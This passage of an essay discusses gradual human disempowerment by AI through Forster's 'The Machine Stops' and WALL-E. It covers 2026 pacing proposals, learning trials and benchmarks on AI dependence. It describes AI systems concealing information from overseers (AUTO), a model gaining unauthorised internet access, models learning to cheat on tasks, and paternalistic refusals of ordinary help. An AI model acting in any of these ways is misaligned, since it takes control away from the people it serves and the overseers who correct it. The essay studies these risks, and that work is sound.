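The end of Forster's story better fits the *accumulative* hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). In this hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. The trigger might be quite modest, something society would have survived earlier. Most writing about AI risk instead concerns what the paper calls the *decisive* route, in which an abrupt event such as an AI takeover destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

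This is close to what happens to the Machine, whose minor faults accumulate until the communication system fails and people can do nothing about it. Kasirzadeh compares the process to the story of a frog in slowly heating water. (Real frogs generally jump out.)

Unlike Kasirzadeh's argument, Kulveit and colleagues' doesn't require anything to break. An economy could run superbly for centuries while people had no influence over it. Services should fail more often or take longer to recover in a society on Kasirzadeh's route, but they might improve in one where people were only losing influence.

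Chin groups both ideas together as gradual loss of control and offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. A large sell order and trading algorithms' reactions to it briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off US shares, though the switch to automated trading had taken years. The crash is a good example of slow change leading to sudden failure, but it is poor evidence of permanent loss of control, since prices recovered within half an hour.

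### People may fight back

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks both accounts leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes things worse. In their accounts, losses lead to more losses, but alarm never leads anyone to stop them, and people just look on as society slides towards disaster.

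Jedlička has plenty of historical counterexamples. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively. Jedlička also cites reactance, the psychological finding that people who feel they are losing a freedom become motivated to regain it. Some people might become attached to an AI that behaves like a carer, while others might rebel against it. He can imagine the two groups becoming political enemies, "AI-loyalists" against "anti-AI radicals".

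Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy. Jedlička therefore doubts that the whole world would follow one path to permanent disempowerment.

His most original point is that the expectation of powerful AI can change society before the AI arrives. He calls this a *social singularity*, a break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. A warning about AI could even turn out to be false because enough people heeded it and prevented what it predicted.

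Duvenaud had addressed some of this in his 80,000 Hours interview, recorded a year earlier. He doesn't expect the public to be passive. If most people depended on government payments, he thinks many would in effect become full-time activists, because politics would be their only way to get richer. Governments would then face constant pressure from whichever group was most influential at the time, which would give them a strong reason to reduce citizens' power. On this view, resistance can speed up the loss of control. He also thinks the gradual stage would probably end in something faster, such as a coup.

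Jedlička has shown that nobody should treat gradual disempowerment as the default path. He is less convincing on whether resistance would succeed, and he concedes that rulers might suppress it and emerge stronger. The machine-breakers of 1812 mostly lost after Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent in troops. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when they won limits on the use of AI after a strike of nearly five months. They could win because the studios had no other way to get good scripts.

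The opposition that Jedlička describes works best while employers and governments still need people, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see. If people wait until they have clearly lost influence, they may no longer be able to resist.

### AI that stays loyal to its users

A different objection is that if everyone has an excellent AI adviser that is honest and loyal, it can warn them that they are losing influence and tell them how to keep it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, develops this objection in the most detail.

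Even if people stop earning wages, somebody will own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all the income goes to their owners, and governments can tax it to support everyone else. The owners don't have to be good at business, because their AI can invest for them. As long as people have the money, they decide what sells, so they keep a good deal of influence over culture even if AI produces most of it.

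The notes accept that this income might go to very few people and that governments might neglect everyone else. But that would concentrate power among humans, so some humans would still be in control. The critic finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main AI powers and companies would lose control too. There are perhaps a few dozen of them, they could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen, and they would have strong reasons to make a deal. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite loyal AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from disloyal AI.

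They also question whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. People are often selfish and incompetent, so an AI that understood their interests and cared about them might make better decisions, and refusing its help could be a serious mistake.

Duvenaud calls loyal AI "the biggest reason for hope", but he gives two reasons why it may not be enough. One is that good advice doesn't make cooperation easy. Before the First World War, many people saw a war coming, and their efforts to protect themselves helped bring it about. An honest adviser might tell a company's boss that all companies would be better off slowing down, but that hers will fail if it slows down alone. She needs an agreement with her rivals, which she may not get.

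His other reason is that powerful institutions may not let people have fully loyal AI. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't help its user build a bomb. But a government might also forbid people's AIs to organise a very effective protest and keep unrestricted systems for itself. Everyone else would have what Duvenaud calls "hobbled civilian versions".

Something similar could happen through ordinary product decisions. *Agentic AI* (2026) examines the contest between users' AI agents and the online platforms where they act. For example, a user might want her agent to compare prices on a shopping site, while the company running the site would rather she saw its advertisements. The paper warns that institutions can turn political questions like this into technical ones. Email companies removed most spam, which pleased nearly everybody, but users lost their say in how the filters work.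 In the same way, people could get better and better AI agents without having much control over whom the agents serve.

On ownership, Duvenaud points out that kings once owned nearly everything and still became figureheads. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because English kings lost power partly by force. Parliament's side fought a civil war and beheaded one king in 1649, and another fled in 1688. Duvenaud's more recent example is that ordinary people couldn't buy shares in Anthropic, however sure they were that AI would succeed. Anthropic has since filed to list its shares, so such barriers can be removed, although people who buy late have already missed much of the growth.

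Neither side can give reliable odds. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him. In its guide, 80,000 Hours says the likelihood of any of these scenarios is very uncertain.

The objection does succeed against the claim that every human would lose power. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires competition so fierce that even the most powerful people, with excellent advice, can't agree to limit it. This is possible, but less plausible than most people losing their influence to a small group. The difference may not matter much to most people, since a passenger on the Axiom is no freer if a human controls the autopilot.

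AUTO is a fairly good example of loyal AI. It does what its owner told it to do and defends his decision against everyone else on board. People therefore need to know whose AI it will be before loyal AI can reassure them. AUTO illustrates this danger, which the critic considers more likely, but it is a poor illustration of gradual disempowerment.

### What has happened so far

Some of these steps are now measurable. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This is strong evidence that machines can quickly take over skilled work, including work that affects all other fields because it determines what the next machines can do.

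However, the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Anthropic is also one of the companies most likely to use AI this way. Change has been slower elsewhere. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) reports that call centres, an obvious target for chatbots, employed only 5.3% fewer people than at their December 2023 peak. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

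Leading a piece of research is different from deciding what research is for. If Anthropic's staff can still reject Claude's plans and choose other goals, they have kept their influence while handing over some of the work. The 26% figure doesn't measure this. A better measure would be how often people overrule the AI on something important, and whether they can bear the consequences of doing so.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. Critics of the company cite this decision. It is also some evidence for the argument about competition, because a company that stops alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. However, the decision may have had several causes, and other events that year are evidence against the argument.

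### "Some invincible pressure"

Forster's Central Committee yields to "some invincible pressure" whose source nobody knows. In 2026, the leaders of the top AI companies could identify the source of the pressure on them quite precisely, and several asked for help resisting it.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

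In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a different proposal, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

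The proposals soon met opposition. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use regulation for their own benefit. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about. More than 1,000 people signed the statement, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

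OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about how to measure AI's progress, and a limit is of little use if companies can't agree on whether somebody has passed it. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

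Sacks could be right that the rules would help the companies proposing them, and the rules could still be good. It matters how far they would set those companies back. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best freely downloadable model, from China, was about three months behind the best public ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of a leading company's advantage, unless its rivals had to wait too. This makes the plan look less like a way to protect a lead, and it shows why nobody wants to go first and why a law in one country may not be enough.

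AI companies can pause work for a short time without an agreement. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. Eleven days is too short to prove much about competition, but the Committee in Forster's story never managed a pause that long.

Jedlička's social singularity describes these months quite well. Before AI had taken over most of the work, people were already acting on what they expected it to become. But by early December they had mostly produced proposals, and the companies were still releasing stronger models.

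The employees who signed the July letter had some leverage over their companies because the companies still needed them. Anthropic estimated that people were leading about three-quarters of its research and development in August. If that share keeps falling, a letter from the staff will have less influence.

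## How an assistant can help without creating dependence

An AI company can change how its assistant answers questions on its own, even if it may need an agreement with other companies before it can slow down. Both stories show what to avoid. Between them, Forster's Machine and the robots of the Axiom always supply the finished result, withhold information people need to make choices, and close off the alternatives, and nobody checks whether the contented people are better off.

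### Four things to avoid

Suppose two people ask an AI assistant for code that removes duplicate names from a customer list. Tom is a web developer who has written such code many times and has a client waiting. Nadia is in the second week of a programming course and has an exam on Friday. Tom should get the finished code, because a lesson about loops would waste his time. If Nadia gets the same code, she can hand it in today but will be stuck in the exam. The assistant would help her more by asking what she has tried, suggesting that she keep a second list of names she has already seen, and leaving her to write the rest.

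A small trial by Shen and Tamkin (reported in InfoQ, 2026) gives some support for treating her differently. In it, 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library and then took a quiz. Those who asked AI about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. They chose how to use the AI, though, so the better engineers may have been more likely to ask about concepts.

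AUTO hides a plant and an order from the captain. An assistant can do similar harm by leaving something out. Suppose it writes code for Tom that treats any two customers with the same name as one person. The code runs without errors, so Tom only discovers the problem when his client has two customers named Maria Silva and one stops getting her invoices. The assistant should have warned him in a sentence and mentioned that comparing email addresses would be safer. It should tell him about the decisions he might have made differently, but it doesn't need to explain every decision in the code.

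In Forster's story, the Central Committee abolishes respirators once hardly anyone wants them. An assistant could take away a client's choice to leave without any announcement. If it manages the client's customer list for a year in a layout nobody else understands, the client can't easily switch to another service or take the work back. To prevent this, the assistant can store the list as an ordinary spreadsheet, keep an untouched copy of the original, and write a page of instructions a new employee could follow.

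The Axiom's passengers are cheerful, which shows that they like the service. Nadia may also thank the assistant every evening, perhaps because it has spared her an hour of frustration. To find out whether she is learning, it could end each session by offering her one problem to solve alone. If she fails on Tuesday, she still has three days to improve.

### Tying your own shoelaces

Stuart Russell thinks a good machine would sometimes refuse to help. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined one telling its owner, "You have to tie your shoelaces yourself", as parents eventually tell a child. Russell wants machines to serve people's preferences, which include a long-run wish to keep their abilities and independence. The machine therefore has to weigh that wish against their wish to have their shoes tied this morning.

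Today's assistants are a long way from helping without creating dependence. Liu and colleagues contrast a mentor, who puts a person's growth ahead of quick results, with AI systems that refuse only for safety reasons. In their study, participants who asked a chatbot for hints did no worse when they later worked alone.

A machine that withholds help for your own good is paternalistic. Parents can do this because they know the child well, the child can't yet judge for herself, and their authority ends when she grows up. None of these reasons applies to an assistant that refuses to help an adult. A man who asks for help with his shoelaces may have arthritis or be late for a train. A machine that kept deciding which chores were good for its owners would keep them in childhood, like Tocqueville's guardians, even if they learned to do those chores well.

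An adult should normally decide which of her own skills to keep. A teacher can reasonably decide for a class, since practice is the purpose of the exercise. A hospital or an airline can insist that its staff practise without the machine, because patients or passengers would suffer if the staff couldn't cope without it. Mill's objection to forcing people to do things for their own good doesn't apply when the rule protects somebody else.

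With everyone else, the assistant should ask in one line whether they want finished code or hints so that they can write it themselves. Tom would tire of the question by the third request, so the assistant should remember his answer.

Nadia has a harder problem, because the finished answer is most tempting when she is most tired. She could tell the assistant on Monday to give her only hints until the exam. If she asks for the answer at midnight on Thursday, the assistant should remind her of Monday's choice and then let her change it. If it refused, it would be enforcing an old order against the person it is supposed to serve, as AUTO does.

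Asking also assumes that people can tell which kind of help is good for them. The best-known experiment on AI and learning gives some reason to doubt that they can.

### Nearly a thousand students in Turkey

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised, and both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

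The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints without giving away the answer. Its instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes teachers expected.

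| Group | Average score in practice | Average score in the exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

(The figures for the two AI groups add the estimated effect to the first group's average.)

Students with GPT Base scored about 50% higher than the first group in practice, but 17% lower in the exam. The exam gap was 5.4 points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 10 points. Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the first group in practice, but no higher in the exam. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the extra success in practice produced no measurable gain in learning.

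The students didn't notice either result. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. Researchers relying on satisfaction surveys would have missed both results.

The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in what they withheld, which weakens the comparison. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it the students' most common question, "What is the answer?" Students might therefore have done badly because its answers were wrong. To check this, the researchers compared problems that GPT Base usually got right with problems it usually got wrong. More frequent reasoning errors did not clearly worsen its effect on exam results, though arithmetic errors may have. They conclude that students mostly used it as a "crutch". A current model would make far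 fewer of these mistakes, which would reduce one source of harm but also make copying more rewarding.

Later trials don't support a general rule that restricted help is safe and unrestricted help is harmful, though the study's new title suggests one. The study was renamed *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* when it appeared in a scientific journal in 2025.

### Whether hints beat answers

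In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that ordinary ChatGPT helped students learn. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half the sessions allowed AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 63.5% and the others 56.3%, a gap of about a third of a question on a five-question test. A week later the gap had shrunk from 7.2 points to 3.9, but the students who had been allowed AI still got better marks for essays they wrote without it.

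Most students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but did no better than students without AI when they wrote alone a week later. This matches the advice for Nadia, but the group was small. About 70% of the students who were allowed AI used it, and only 9% of those users, around seven people, mainly had it write for them.

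Contractor and Reyes also reviewed 14 earlier trials that compared students who had used AI with students who had not, on a test taken without help. Five of the trials included both a freer and a more restricted version of the AI: those by Bastani and colleagues; Bassner and colleagues (2026), in Munich; Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025); Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026); and Hou and colleagues (2026). The table gives each version's effect in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.2 would move a student in the middle of a class past about 8% of her classmates.

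| Trial | What the restricted version did | Effect of freer AI | Effect of restricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, mathematics | Gave hints and withheld answers | -0.19 | -0.01 |
| Bassner and colleagues, programming | Gave hints and withheld full solutions | -0.01 | -0.07 |
| Fischer and colleagues, economics | Became available after ten minutes of reading alone | +0.34 | +0.13 |
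| Franco and colleagues, Esperanto | Came with brief advice on using AI to learn | +0.04 | -0.12 |
| Hou and colleagues, construction engineering | Came with a structured way of writing questions | +0.09 | +0.86 |

The restricted version did better in two trials and worse in three, and several of the differences may be due to chance. So hints don't guarantee learning, and free access often does no harm.

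The results are probably mixed because the AI took over different parts of the work. The Turkish students needed practice at solving problems, and GPT Base solved the problems for them. Fischer and colleagues' students needed to understand two textbook chapters, and they still had to do that themselves when a tutor explained a chapter. If this is right, an assistant should first work out which step a learner needs to practise, and can help freely with everything else. Nadia has to write the loop herself, but the assistant can explain an error message or make up customer names to test the code on without hurting her learning.

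Hints may also improve motivation. Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) found that a hint-giving tutor and unrestricted AI both raised scores on the exercise and reduced frustration, but only the tutor increased students' interest in the work for its own sake. The university's summary says unrestricted AI leads to "less learning", but the trial found no significant difference in learning between the groups.

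Another approach is to delay the help. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote hints for programs with mistakes, with AI help from the start, AI help later or no AI help. In a later test, those with immediate help averaged 4.75 out of 10, those with delayed help 5.67 and those with none 5.70. This is weak evidence, because only 62 students took that test and the group with immediate help had also started with the lowest scores. Even at face value, delayed help was only about as good as no help.

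The largest of these trials had a better result. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, covered 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Half the mathematics classes spent some of their lessons using Guided Learning, a version of Google's Gemini that asked a question in about 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2%. After eight weeks, these classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead of those with ordinary teaching. But their teachers had also planned the lessons, put students in pairs and led discussions, so the trial can't show how much the chatbot's questions contributed. Strong students benefited most. Google estimates that students who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while those who started equally far below gained about 0.06.

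### What the companies have promised

The companies' published rules address reliance, though mostly in general terms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its assistant Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. The January 2026 version accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude should then just provide it. The case is different if the person has said she wants to improve. Claude should also avoid encouraging people to use it more than is good for them. When someone relies on it for emotional support, Claude can provide that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

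OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec*, deals most directly with emotional reliance. A section added in October 2025 says models should support people's ties to the real world and avoid language that could isolate them. In one example about schoolwork, a tutoring service has told the model to give hints, and the model should keep to hints even if a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. Whoever set up the tutor therefore decides how much help it gives, and an adult who wants the answer can use an ordinary chat instead.

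Anthropic's test works well for Tom and Nadia because both know what they want from the code. It works less well for someone who has depended on a service all her life. Vashti would endorse her reliance on the Machine however long she reflected on it. An assistant would need to offer a person like her some experience of the alternative before her endorsement meant much.

### What assistants do when people ask for hints

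A company's rules show how it wants its models to behave, but someone still has to test whether they do. The most relevant test is *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025). The paper opens with Kuno's complaint that people can no longer make the Machine do their will, and it names *WALL-E* among the works that express the same worry.

The benchmark covers six kinds of behaviour, with 500 invented requests for each. One AI model wrote the requests and another marked the replies, taking points off for specified faults. The scores below are averages for 25 models.

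| What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask when a request lacks crucial information | 24% |
| Respect a user's unusual values | 42% |
| Correct a false statement that the user hasn't asked about | 40% |
| Leave important life decisions to the user | 39% |
| Help the user learn without giving the answer | 34% |
| Decline to act as a partner, friend or professional adviser | 33% |

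The score for learning is the most worrying, because the tests didn't involve overruling anyone. In one, a statistics student asks the assistant to walk her through a puzzling result "without directly explaining it". Assistants typically answered such requests with a detailed explanation that ended with the answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best with 62%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 43%. Asking Nadia whether she wants hints doesn't help if the assistant then ignores her choice.

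Newer models asked for missing information much more often. Four of the latest in the study scored between 62% and 81% on this, while 12 older ones scored under 10%. But on declining to take on personal or professional relationships, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% and its later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%. Anthropic's models did best overall, but they did worst at respecting unusual values.

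Some of the marking is debatable. The assistant loses points for choosing between two jobs for an adult who asks it to and explains why she would like someone else to decide, though her request may be sensible. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people disagree about such cases, and they warn companies against training models to raise their scores. When 468 people marked some of the replies, the AI marker's scores agreed with their average better than individual people's scores agreed with one another.

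The benchmark also measures what models write rather than how it affects readers, and the trials of hints show that a good response doesn't guarantee a good effect. The newest models it covers date from August 2025, before Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether current models follow either company's rules on reliance.

### The commercial pull

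Chalkidis and Søgaard see no apparent economic reason for AI companies to encourage people to use their products less. They offer no sales figures, but the argument is plausible. If one assistant gives Nadia a hint at midnight, she can get the answer from another in ten seconds. The first company loses a customer, and she still doesn't practise. User ratings add to the pressure to give answers, because they often reward whatever pleases people at the time.

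A company that charges per request or sells advertising earns more when people use its assistant more. With a flat monthly fee, each extra request costs the company money, so it has no reason to prolong conversations. But it can still profit from dependence, because a customer who can no longer write a report alone will find it hard to cancel.

Some buyers of AI assistants want the people using them to learn. A school that pays for an AI tutor will probably drop it if exam results fall, which gives Google a reason to offer Guided Learning and to test it. Employers are less dependable supporters of learning, because managers judged on quarterly output may neglect their staff's skills.

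Chalkidis and Søgaard want information campaigns, regulation, and assistants that get people to use their memory, attention and judgment during a task. Regulators would find it hard to define how much help is too much, because the same twenty lines of code suit Tom but not Nadia. They could more easily require every assistant to offer a setting for hints, and test whether it works.

### The stories as training text

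Language models learn from huge amounts of text, which probably includes Forster's story and many summaries of *WALL-E*. Experiments suggest that writing about AI can affect how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained fairly small models on varying amounts of such writing. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut such choices from 45% to 9%. Later training as a chat assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that documents merely describing how models cheat on tasks could make a model cheat more, though further training removed the worst of this behavior.

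Neither experiment used "The Machine Stops" or *WALL-E*, and nobody seems to have trained a model on either work to see what changes. *SciFi-Benchmark* used a scene from *WALL-E* to question models, not to train them. Both experiments relied on large sets of documents written for the purpose, so one short story would probably have far less effect.

A model might learn secrecy from AUTO, or it might learn from both works that people come to harm when machines do everything for them. For most of the story, the Machine's main fault is that it is too obliging. The experiments looked for plainly bad conduct, such as cheating, and didn't test whether reading about the Machine would make an assistant more or less willing to do Nadia's homework.
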